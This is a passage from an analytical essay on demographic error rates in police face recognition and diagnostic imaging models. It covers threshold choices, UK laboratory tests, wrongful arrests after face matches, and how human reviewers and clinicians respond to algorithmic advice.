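The statistical support for this rule is weaker than it looks. The study reports P values as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, but its rank-sum test can't produce a value below about 6 × 10⁻²⁵ when comparing two sets of 42 results. The researchers presumably tested their 1,000 random resamples instead, as in the CheXzero study. The 42 results also overlap because they reuse the same collections and diseases. The rule is a sensible way to choose between otherwise similar models, but it can't replace local testing. For a rare disease, though, a hospital could need years to find the roughly 500 sick patients per group needed for a precise test.

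## Match thresholds and diagnostic cut-offs

An operator can change how many mistakes a finished system makes, and on whom, by moving its threshold. In a 2018 test, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, to search for every member of the US Congress in a gallery of 25,000 arrest photographs. The service returned false matches for 28 of the 535 members. People of colour held about 20% of the seats but accounted for 39% of the false matches.

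The ACLU had used Amazon's default threshold of 80%. Amazon replied that police should use 99%, and that its own test of more than 850,000 faces at that setting had produced no false matches. Both results are believable, but nothing required police to change the default. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, an early customer, told the website Gizmodo in 2019 that it didn't set a threshold at all.

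Chance alone would produce such a high share of people of colour less than 2% of the time. But the gallery may explain some of this disparity, because a Black member of Congress has more potential lookalikes in a set of arrest photographs with many Black faces. Amazon's reply was also incomplete, since a count of false matches doesn't show how many true matches the stricter threshold would miss.

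### The test of the Police National Database

The National Physical Laboratory measured both kinds of error in its 2025 test of the Cognitec software that searches Britain's Police National Database. The 401 volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras and from the Police Cadets. The gallery held about 180,000 custody photographs, roughly 30,000 of each sex in each of three ethnic groups. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the gallery and 3,914 for volunteers who were not.

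| Threshold | TPIR, Black men | TPIR, Asian men | FPIR, white men | FPIR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 83.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 95.3% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 98.9% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 100.0% | 1.6% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 8.4% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the software returned no false matches for anyone, but it missed 17% of the Black men who were in the gallery and only 1% of the Asian men. At 0.8, it found about 99% of people in every ethnic group, but the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 0.04% for white people and 9.9% for Black women. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 therefore removed the gap in false matches but created one in missed matches, so which threshold looks fair depends on which error is compared.

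The 0.04% rate probably comes from a single false match, because its standard error is also 0.04%. The 250-fold ratio between it and the rate for Black women is therefore very uncertain, but the difference is real. The margin of error for Black women is about 5 percentage points either way, so their true rate is unlikely to be much below 5%. Black men had a false positive identification rate of only 0.4% at the same threshold, so the combined rate of 5.5% for Black people is not a good estimate for either sex.

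Unexpectedly, the FPIR at a threshold of 0.8 was higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%), whereas NIST has found more false matches among the elderly. A likely reason is that three-quarters of the gallery's photographs showed people aged 40 or under, so older volunteers had fewer lookalikes of their own age.

### Who the police search for

When police search a gallery for a face, a false match mainly affects the person in the gallery whom the software wrongly flags as a possible suspect. Most wrong candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image, so who comes under suspicion depends largely on whom police search for.

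The laboratory estimated the size of this effect by reweighting its searches for people who were not in the gallery. At a threshold of 0.7, with searches split equally among the six groups, Black women accounted for 37% of the wrong top candidates and white men for 4%. When the searches matched the mix of people arrested in England and Wales, the figures were 9% and 29%. The laboratory concludes that the mix of people searched for can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does.

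| Group | Share of searches, following arrests | Share of wrong top candidates, no threshold | Share of wrong top candidates, threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |

The conclusion holds for the totals, but the algorithm makes a large difference to some groups. Asian men make up 7% of the searches in this example and 27% of the wrong candidates at a threshold of 0.7. The threshold makes the mix of wrong candidates more lopsided, but it also makes wrong candidates much rarer, since only 13% of these searches would return anyone.

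Police decisions can also make some groups more likely to be searched for than others. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026), which relies on reporting by the Guardian, gives figures for searches that officers run on the spot with a smartphone photo. In 2025, ethnic minority people made up 24% of those scanned, compared with 11% of those arrested in the area and about 7% of its population, though the force scanned only 271 people. Even an algorithm with equal error rates would expose a group to more false matches if officers searched for its members more often.

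### A threshold raised and lowered again

British police chiefs learned in September 2024 from an earlier review by the laboratory that the database software returned more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the order a month later after forces complained that they were losing leads. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from the council's documents that under the higher threshold the bias fell significantly and the share of searches yielding a possible match dropped from 56% to 14%.

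Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test. At that volume, the higher threshold would have left about 10,500 more searches a month without a possible match.

How much the police lost depends on how many of those leads were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 reduced the overall TPIR by only 8 points. If police images were as good as the volunteers' photographs, most of the lost leads would have been false. But police often search with blurred frames from security cameras, on which true matches score lower, so the higher threshold probably removed some correct leads too. Wilding and Boffey do not mention anyone checking a sample of the lost leads to see whether most were correct or false.

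The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in use. The Home Office says that, at the operational threshold, the software finds a person who is in the gallery more than 99% of the time. In the test, the overall TPIR was 99.0% at 0.8 and 97.4% at 0.85. If the official figure comes from the same test, the threshold is probably 0.8 or lower, where at least a tenth of searches for Black women outside the gallery returned a false match. That is hard to reconcile with the Home Office's statement that the bias is confined to limited circumstances.

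The official defence is that a trained operator and an investigator check every candidate. However, police inspectors found in 2026 that some investigators made too few further enquiries, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026). Outside scrutiny of the threshold was also weak. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias until late 2025, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. No UK statute deals specifically with police face recognition, although the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) is a step towards one.

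### From one comparison to a whole gallery

NIST's formula for false matches in a search assumes that the N comparisons are independent. Each one avoids a false match with probability 1 − FMR, so all of them do with probability (1 − FMR)^N. The probability of at least one false match is therefore

FPIR ≈ 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

For a gallery of 180,000, raising the false match rate (FMR) from one in ten million to one in a million raises the false positive identification rate (FPIR) from 1.8% to 16.5%.

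A loose threshold can make the difference between groups look smaller in searches, because an FPIR can't exceed 100%. At a threshold of 0.7, the FPIR is 71.6% for Black women and 8.4% for white men, a ratio of 8.5. By the formula, these rates correspond to about 7 and 0.5 false matches per million single comparisons, a ratio of 14.

The real database holds about 19 million images, over 100 times as many as the test gallery. At a threshold of 0.85, the overall FPIR in the test was 0.2%. For a gallery of 19 million with the same mix of people, the formula gives roughly 20%. At 0.9, the FPIR in the test was zero, but a test of 3,914 searches can't rule out a true rate of 0.08%, which would grow to about 8% in the larger gallery.

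The real database also has a different mix of people. If that mix resembles the mix of people arrested, the database has more than 400 times as many images of white men as the test gallery, but only about six times as many of Black women. Searches for white men would then encounter far more lookalikes than they did in the test, which would narrow the gap in FPIR and might reverse it. In any one search for someone else of the same race and sex, a Black woman in the database would still be more likely to be wrongly returned than a white man.

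These projections assume that the software makes N separate comparisons, but NIST warns that some search algorithms don't. An algorithm that adjusts its scores to the gallery might produce far fewer false matches in a large database than the formula predicts.

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same volunteers. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that true matches scored between 3981 and 18922, and the highest-scoring non-matches between 1077 and 3051. Because these ranges don't overlap, any threshold from 3052 to 3981 gave a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 100% and a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of zero for every group.

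Group differences reappeared outside that range. At a threshold of 7727, the true positive identification rate (TPIR) was 90.2% for Black women and 98.3% for Asian men. At a threshold of 2010, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, though the differences by ethnicity were not statistically significant.

The new algorithm appears to be fairer, and not only because its threshold can be set in a gap. At settings where the overall FPIR was 2.7% for the old algorithm and 2.0% for the new one, the old algorithm's rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women. With the new algorithm, the rates were 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for white women.

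The perfect range may not hold in practice. Poor images lower the scores of true matches, and a much larger gallery raises the score of the best-matching stranger, so the two sets of scores could meet. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says that the service will be monitored in use and that its settings may change as a matter of police policy. A force short of leads could therefore ask for a lower threshold again.

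### Live cameras in London, Cardiff and Essex

London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use NEC's NeoFace algorithm to compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. In 2022, volunteers walked past the cameras at five real deployments in London and Cardiff to test the system. Mansfield (2023) reports in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* that at the default threshold of 0.6, the system recognized 89% of volunteers on the watchlist. With a watchlist of 178,000, it falsely matched 0.30% of those not on it, which scales down to about 1 in 6,000 for a list of 10,000.

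The system made no false matches at a threshold of 0.64. At 0.56 it falsely matched 33 volunteers, of whom 22 were Black, 8 Asian and 3 white, although Black volunteers made only 29% of the passes. Mansfield recommends a threshold of 0.6 or higher, at which the system met the study's standard of fairness.

The laboratory treats a system as equitable if there is no difference between groups, or if the difference is not statistically significant or is too small to matter in use. A small test meets this standard more easily because a difference is less likely to reach statistical significance. At a threshold of 0.6, with the face detection settings that gave the 89%, the system falsely matched seven volunteers, four of them Asian and three Black. White volunteers made 45% of the passes, so if everyone were equally at risk, there would be only about a 1.5% chance that none of the seven was white.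 This comparison was chosen after seeing the data, which weakens it as evidence of a difference, but seven people are too few to establish equality. For missed matches, the system recognized 83% of Black women and 90% of everyone else, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051).

Whether ordinary searches of stored photographs show demographic variation depends on the measure used. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* reports none, because every search for a person in the gallery succeeded. But in Mansfield's figures, Black volunteers were 11 of the 17 people who scored at least 0.56 against a stranger.

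False alerts have been rare in live use. POST, the UK Parliament's research office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were correct, at a threshold of 0.6. With ten false alerts among millions of faces, the risk to any one passer-by is small, but ten is too few to compare groups reliably.

A threshold that is fair in one system may be unfair in another. Essex Police said it would set its cameras to "0.6 or above" to equalize false matches. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that this figure came from the test of NEC's algorithm, whereas Essex uses Corsight's, which has its own scale. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, had already told MPs that the NEC test was a snapshot of one version of one system, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met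 Police use of facial recognition*.

The laboratory later tested Corsight's algorithm itself. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no statistically significant differences between groups at thresholds of 55 and 63. Essex Police nevertheless acknowledges in *LFR understanding the results* (2026) that this test and a second study found disparities in how often the software correctly identified people, though neither found excessive false matches.

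### When equal criteria conflict

Choosing a cut-off for a diagnostic model involves the same trade-off, with a further complication when a disease is more common in one group. A doctor who receives a positive result wants to know the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive results that are correct. The PPV depends on both the model and the prevalence p, the share of patients who have the disease.

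Out of all patients, a share p × sensitivity are sick and test positive. A share (1 − p) × FPR are healthy and test positive, where FPR is the false positive rate, or 1 minus specificity. By definition, the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and solving for FPR gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

Suppose a hospital wants a PPV of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.8 in two groups, and the disease affects 10% of the first group and 20% of the second. Among 1,000 patients in the first group, the model detects 80 of the 100 sick people. A PPV of 0.5 means it also flags 80 of the 900 healthy people, an FPR of 8.9%. Among 1,000 patients in the second group, it detects 160 of the 200 sick people and flags 160 of the 800 healthy people, an FPR of 20%. Healthy people in the second group are more than twice as likely to get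 a false alarm, even though a positive result is equally reliable in both groups.

The hospital could instead hold the FPR at 8.9% and the sensitivity at 80% in both groups. A positive result would then be correct 50% of the time in the first group and 69% in the second. If the hospital required both PPV and FPR to be equal across groups, sensitivity in the second group would have to fall to 36%, and the test would miss 128 of that group's 200 sick patients.

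Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017 in a study of scores that predict reoffending, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for calibrated scores. The conflict disappears if prevalence is equal or the model makes no mistakes. Making a model more accurate also reduces the conflict, which a new cut-off can't do.

The choice between the criteria should depend on how the result will be used. When a scan decides whether a patient with a collapsed lung gets urgent treatment, the main danger is a missed case, so equal sensitivity across groups matters most. If a positive result leads straight to a risky biopsy, it matters more that positive results are equally reliable across groups.

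The same arithmetic applies to a police search, with p as the chance that the person is in the gallery. If only 10% of the people police search for are in the gallery, the old British software at a threshold of 0.8 would find the right person in about 10% of searches for Black women and return only strangers in about 9%. In searches for white people, it would also find the right person about 10% of the time but return only strangers just 0.04% of the time. An investigator who gave every match equal weight would be wrong almost half the time about Black women and less than 1% of the time about white people.

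### Separate thresholds for each group

If a single threshold produces unequal errors, one remedy is to set a different threshold for each group. The laboratory's figures for the old police software suggest that this would work on good photographs. White men would have an FPIR of 1.6% and a TPIR of 99.3% at a threshold of 0.75, and Black women would have an FPIR of 1.2% and a TPIR of 98.0% at 0.85.

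Separate cut-offs could also narrow some of the gaps in chest X-ray models. In the Boston patients under 40 whom Lotfinia's team studied, the median model gave fewer false alarms for Hispanic patients than for white patients but missed disease more often. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the average scores of sick and healthy patients are about 1.1 standard deviations apart in both groups. Lowering the cut-off for Hispanic patients until their false alarm rate matched the white patients' 28% would raise their detection rate from 50% to about 71%, compared with 70% for white patients. These figures are medians over many models, so the calculation is only a guide. Separate cut-offs also can't fix a model that ranks one group's patients less accurately, as seems to happen for patients with darker skin.

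To apply a separate threshold to each group, the operator has to know which group a person belongs to. A hospital may have this on record, though often in crude categories. The police usually don't know who is in the probe image, and guessing someone's race from a blurred frame would introduce new errors. They could use the group recorded for each photograph in the gallery, but those records may be wrong, and people of mixed heritage may fit none of the categories.

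The legal objection to separate thresholds is that they treat people differently because of race or sex. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests. That rule doesn't cover police searches or diagnosis, but a public body that classifies people by race must generally meet strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, less favourable treatment because of race is direct discrimination, which a good purpose generally can't justify. A police force might argue that a stricter threshold protects Black women from false matches, and a white man could object that he faces a looser one. It is unclear which argument a court would accept.

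Doctors have been more willing to adjust tests for age than for race. They already use a higher cut-off for older patients in the D-dimer blood test for clots. In 2021, American kidney specialists recommended dropping race from the standard estimate of kidney function. The race adjustment had made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier and could delay referral for a transplant. A race-specific cut-off for an X-ray model would go against that trend, even if it was meant to find more disease.

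### Score normalization

Score normalization avoids most of the legal difficulty because it doesn't use group labels. The software compares the probe with many other people's photographs and measures how many standard deviations a candidate's score is above the average for strangers. Suppose two candidates each score 0.8 against different probes. If strangers average 0.3 against the first probe and 0.45 against the second, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both cases, the normalized scores are 5 and 3.5. A single threshold of 4 would accept the first match and reject the second.

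In 2020 Philipp Terhörst and colleagues tested a method that sorts faces into clusters with similar embeddings, finds the threshold each cluster needs for the same false match rate, and adjusts the scores to compensate. They reported that it reduced bias between men and women by up to 82.7% and improved overall accuracy. They tested it on public research collections, which may not resemble a police database.

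Commercial search algorithms may already do something similar, which could explain why NIST found even results for NEC and a few other vendors in 2019. But NEC's live system still produced an imbalance at low thresholds in 2022, so choosing one of these vendors doesn't guarantee even error rates. The method also depends on the comparison photographs. If few of them show Black women, the average stranger will score low against a Black woman's probe, and the correction will be too small.

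For police searches, a stricter threshold for everybody is the simplest option and raises no question of unequal treatment. At a threshold of 0.85, the old software's FPIR was at most 1.2% for any combination of ethnicity and sex, and its TPIR was at least 95.3%. The stricter threshold would miss more true matches on poor images, as the complaints of 2024 suggest. Hospitals are less able to take this approach, because raising the cut-off to prevent false alarms would miss more disease in every group.

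## How police officers and clinicians act on the output

In both fields, a person usually reviews the software's output before acting on it. The Home Office cites this review when it defends the British police software, and hospitals normally leave the final diagnosis to a doctor. Review prevents harm only if the reviewer notices the software's mistakes. False matches are hard to notice because the software picks out the people who look most like the suspect.

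### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. A surveillance camera filmed him in poor light, wearing a baseball cap. Five months later, an analyst with the Michigan State Police ran a still from the video through a database that included driving licence photographs. The search returned a list of candidates, and the ninth was an old licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man who lived in a Detroit suburb. The analyst sent it to the Detroit police with a warning in capital letters that the match was only a lead and not probable cause, the standard of evidence that American police need for an arrest.

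The police put Williams's photograph in a line-up with five others and showed the line-up to a security contractor for the shop. She had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft itself. She picked Williams, and the police used her choice to get a warrant.

Nobody checked where Williams had been at the time. He had been driving home from work and had posted a video from his car. In January 2020 police arrested him outside his house, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and detained him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the still, he held it next to his face to show that he was not the man in it. Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later, and Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024.

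Several people had compared Williams with the thief by then. They all relied on his appearance, which was also the only reason he was a suspect.

### Later arrests

Journalists and lawyers have since uncovered similar cases elsewhere in the United States.

| Person | Arrest | Time in custody | Evidence pointing to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | New Jersey, 2019 | 10 days | He was miles away and had an alibi |
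| Christopher Gatlin | St. Louis, 2021 | More than 16 months | He had no known link to the scene, and the victim had a head injury and little memory of the attack |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, 2023 | About 11 hours | She was eight months pregnant, and nobody had described the robber as pregnant |
| Trevis Williams | New York, 2025 | More than 2 days | He was about eight inches taller than the man the victim described, and his phone was miles away |

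Three cases that came to wide attention in 2026 involve police in and around Jacksonville, Florida. The most detailed account is in ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), which gives only the plaintiff's side. Robert Dillon, a 52-year-old crab fisherman, was one of the candidates returned by a facial recognition search for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's. The search used an image from grainy surveillance footage. Police described the result as a 93% match, according to News4JAX (2026), although such scores aren't probabilities.

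Dillon lived more than 300 miles away, while the suspect was supposedly a regular customer. Number-plate cameras had no record of Dillon's vehicles in the county around that time. His lawyers allege that the officer left these facts out of the warrant application and relied on a line-up he had shown to someone who had not seen the crime. The city has said it does not comment on pending litigation, according to News From The States. Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks, but Dillon needed nearly a year to clear his record, according to Good Morning America.

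Jalil Richardson, of Charlotte, North Carolina, went to jail over a car theft in Jacksonville. He was held for nearly three months according to the complaint, or more than 50 days according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026). The third man, whom reporters call Nick, was the victim of a mistake in a child-sex sting. The mistake cost him $45,000 and led to a court order separating him from his daughter, according to Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*. The deputy responsible is not on the local list of unreliable officers, according to Webster-Bass (2026), in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops*.

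### Why a line-up repeats the mistake

In more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests that the ACLU counts, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo line-up after face recognition software had suggested that person. A line-up should test a suspect whom the police found in some other way, such as through a tip or a stolen phone. An innocent suspect found this way has no particular reason to look like the offender. But face recognition software searches millions of photographs for the closest lookalike. The police then fill the line-up with people who resemble the suspect, but these people usually look less like the offender than the suspect does. A witness who picks the best likeness will therefore tend to pick the person the software suggested.

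Invented numbers can illustrate how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose a witness picks the real offender from a line-up 60% of the time. The witness picks an innocent suspect 10% of the time if the police found that person through a tip, and 40% of the time if they used the software. In both cases, the police initially think the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent. Being picked by the witness raises the chance of guilt to 86% for the suspect found through a tip, but only to 60% for the one found with the software.

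The problem is worse when the witness has only seen the surveillance footage, as in Robert Williams's case. Such a witness has no memory of seeing the offender in person and is only repeating the software's comparison, with less training in comparing faces.

### Counting the cases

The ACLU counted 15 people in June 2026, three months after the Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine. Nick's case came to light later and probably adds one more. Dillon's lawyers have also spoken of more than two dozen people since 2019, according to News4JAX. The lower figure is easier to check because the complaint names almost everyone counted.

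Any such count is a minimum, because defendants often don't learn that a search led the police to them, and those who plead guilty may never have a chance to challenge it. Cases can also take years to become public, so some wrongful arrests from the last few years are probably still unknown. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma in June 2021, but her case wasn't reported until April 2026. Gatlin's took more than three years to become public.

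The count can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many arrests have followed a search. FACES, the Florida database that produced Dillon's name, holds more than 38.5 million images and handles more than 8,000 searches a month. Dillon's lawyers believe that the sheriff's office running it doesn't audit its accuracy. Without the number of correct arrests, 15 mistakes could mean that the technology is very reliable in practice or that it is dangerous. Error rates can't be compared by race either. Most of the people in the known cases are Black, but the risk to a Black suspect also depends on how often police search for Black suspects.

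### The British inspection

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMICFRS), which inspects the police in England and Wales, published a report on searches of stored photographs in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, which relays the Guardian's account, some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence and not evidence, or that they had to make further enquiries before acting on it. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and acted inappropriately as a result. Some users also searched with blurred images or pictures containing several faces.

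These findings describe how some officers work, but they don't show how many innocent people the police arrested. In one case that fits the pattern, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, 26, in February 2026 for a burglary in a city he had never visited. Bot Mutiny reports that the software had confused him with another man of South Asian heritage.

Poor records make such mistakes harder to count. Police don't always log their searches, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. The article cites the inspectorate's total of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. The ICO has also found weaknesses in training and senior oversight, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

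Most possible matches probably don't produce a lead. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner reviewed 4,006 searches by Scottish police and found that only 81, or 2%, produced a positive match or lead. These searches covered two databases, one of them for images of child abuse, so they may not be comparable with searches in England and Wales. But if they returned candidates nearly as often, staff must have rejected almost all of them. This is the best evidence that human review is useful. It also means that reviewers mostly see wrong candidates, and if they approve even a small share of these, the mistaken approvals could outnumber the correct ones.

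### Who gets scanned

Officers also decide whose face to search for. The South Wales figures on smartphone scans cover only 271 people, about 65 of whom were from ethnic minorities. If officers had scanned ethnic minority people in proportion to their 11% share of arrests, they would have scanned about 30. Even with so few scans, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Arrests are an imperfect comparison. Only somewhat more than half of the scans were of people whom officers suspected of a crime, of being on the run or of breaching bail. Others were of people at risk of harm, missing people and, about once a fortnight, a dead body. Officers may also scan people mainly when they can't identify them another way, which could be more common in some groups. But if officers already arrest ethnic minority people too readily, comparing scans with arrests makes the scans look fairer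 than they are. According to Bot Mutiny, the force told the Guardian that the figures raised concerns about disproportionality and that it was reviewing its approach.

About half of the matches (48%) led to an arrest, and a third led to no further action. The figures do not show how many matches were wrong, or whether this varied by ethnicity.

More forces are adopting these scans. Merseyside Police tried the app on 125 officers' phones, and West Yorkshire Police expected to introduce it in 2026, according to Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps*. For live cameras, the equivalent choice is who goes on the watchlist. Computer Weekly reports that senior officers from London and South Wales told a parliamentary committee in 2023 that they selected images by category of crime instead of assessing the threat from each person. If police have recorded more people from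 one group under those crimes, the watchlist will also include more people from that group.

### How well people check a match

People are bad at comparing unfamiliar faces. David White and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave people lists of candidates that software had selected from a large database of passport photographs. The participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adults. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist examiners with long training did better by 20 percentage points but still made errors on about 30% of the lists.

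Reviewers also have more trouble with faces of other races. *Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias in Memory for Faces* (Christian Meissner and John Brigham, 2001) combined the results of 39 papers with almost 5,000 participants. People were 1.56 times as likely to mistake a new face for one they had seen before if it was of another race. These studies tested memory, whereas a reviewer has both pictures on the screen. But a 2011 study of British and Egyptian participants by Ahmed Megreya and colleagues also found the effect in side-by-side comparisons. A mostly white team of reviewers may therefore have the most trouble with some of the same faces as the software does.

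Reviewers would not remove the inequality even if they were equally accurate with every group. Suppose they rejected 90% of the false matches that the old British software returned at a threshold of 0.8. The false positive rate would fall from 9.9% to about 1% for Black women, and from 0.04% to 0.004% for white people. The gap would be much smaller, which matters to the people affected, but the ratio between the two rates would be the same.

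The software's answer can also influence the reviewer. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (2020), John Howard and colleagues asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some volunteers first saw a label saying that a computer or another person had judged the faces to be the same person or different people. The labels moved their ratings by a full step on the scale. The volunteers could still tell matching pairs from non-matching ones as well as before, but a "same" label made them more likely to call any pair a match. Psychologists call deference to a machine "automation bias," but the volunteers were influenced just as much when the label supposedly came from a person.

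Jonathon Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, found that combining an examiner's rating with the best algorithm's score was more accurate than combining two examiners' ratings. The examiners had made their judgments without seeing the algorithm's, which suggests that reviewers should make up their minds before they see the score. A reviewer who starts from a ranked list of candidates with scores has already lost much of that independence.

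### A rule requiring other evidence

Many police officials argue that unequal error rates in facial recognition matter little if officers treat a match only as a lead and arrest nobody without other evidence. The known cases partly support this argument, because in most of them an hour spent checking the suspect's alibi, phone location or height would have prevented the arrest.

However, rules of this kind were already in force. Michigan's warning to the Detroit police was explicit. The Jacksonville Beach police had a written order from 2022 that called results "strictly investigative leads". Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, has said he would probably throw an officer out of his office for offering a match alone as probable cause, yet his officers arrested Richardson. Dillon's lawyers point out that the Jacksonville Beach order did not explain how to judge the quality of an image, what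 other evidence an officer needed or what to tell the judge.

A stronger rule would specify what counts as other evidence. It should exclude line-ups and officers' own comparisons of photographs, because both depend on the same resemblance that produced the match. Detroit and Indiana already forbid arrests that rest only on a match and a line-up. The rule should also require officers to look for evidence that would clear the suspect, because an officer who looks only for confirmation can usually find some. In a database of millions, a few lookalikes will live near the scene or have a similar offence on their record.

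A rule like this would probably have prevented most of the known wrongful arrests, and police could adopt it without waiting for an algorithm with equal error rates. It would do less for people the police investigate and then clear. A visit from detectives about a child-luring case can do lasting damage even without an arrest, and groups with more false matches would still get more of these visits.

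### Doctors and AI advice

Doctors can check a diagnostic model's advice against a patient's history and other tests, so they are better placed to catch its errors than a reviewer who has only two photographs. Yet in the main experiment on skin tone, a model's advice helped doctors more with light skin than with dark skin.

Matthew Groh and colleagues recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors from 39 countries for *Deep Learning-Aided Decision Support for Diagnosis of Skin Disease Across Skin Tones* (2024). The doctors looked at photographs from a set of 364 covering 46 skin diseases and could suggest several diagnoses for each. Without AI help, the dermatologists included the right disease 38% of the time and the primary care doctors 19% of the time. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin. Dermatologists were also less likely to recommend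 a biopsy for a type of skin lymphoma when the patient had dark skin.

The doctors then saw a model's suggestion and could revise their answers. Accuracy rose by more than a third in both groups, and reached as much as 60% for dermatologists and 47% for primary care doctors. The dermatologists improved by similar amounts on light and dark skin. The primary care doctors improved more on light skin, so the gap between their accuracy on light and dark skin widened.

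The model is an unlikely cause, because Groh's team chose one that was about equally accurate on light and dark skin. A more likely explanation is that doctors have to decide whether each suggestion fits the photograph, and primary care doctors may find it harder to recognize a correct suggestion on dark skin if they trained mostly on pictures of light skin. Dermatologists have seen more of both light and dark skin. If so, equalizing a model's error rates won't be enough to equalize the care patients get from doctors who use it.

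The patients with dark skin still got more accurate diagnoses than they would have without the model. A clinic that refused to use it for fairness reasons would leave such patients worse off. The experiment was also harder than ordinary practice, because the doctors had only one photograph and could not question or examine the patient.

### When the advice is wrong

Other experiments have tested what happens when the model is biased. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure, including chest X-rays. Some clinicians saw advice from a normal model and others from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that diagnosed pneumonia in every patient aged 80 or over.

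| Advice | Change in clinicians' accuracy, from 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with an explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with an explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations were heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. For a biased model, they highlighted areas irrelevant to the disease. This should have alerted the clinicians, but the maps made little difference. Regulators and vendors often present explanations as a safeguard, and this result is a good reason not to rely on them.

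Experience gives radiologists some protection against wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with advice they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the right grade 82% of the time when the advice was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The study didn't compare groups of patients, but if a model gave wrong advice more often about one group, much of that difference would presumably carry over into the radiologists' reports. The effect would be larger in hospitals with less experienced radiologists.

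The wording of a model's advice also matters. *Mitigating the Impact of Biased Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Decision-Making* (Adam et al., 2022) describes an experiment in which clinicians and members of the public read about men in a mental health crisis and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. Participants showed no bias against Black or Muslim men when they decided alone, but they often followed a biased model that told them what to do. When the same model only flagged a risk of violence, without recommending an action, their choices remained unbiased. This approach would be worth trying with scans, where a model could mark a suspicious area without naming a disease.

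### Harm to identified patients

There seems to be no public case of a named patient harmed because an imaging model was less accurate for people of their race, sex or skin tone. The evidence of unequal errors in medicine comes from test sets and experiments like these, and most of the models tested were never in clinical use.

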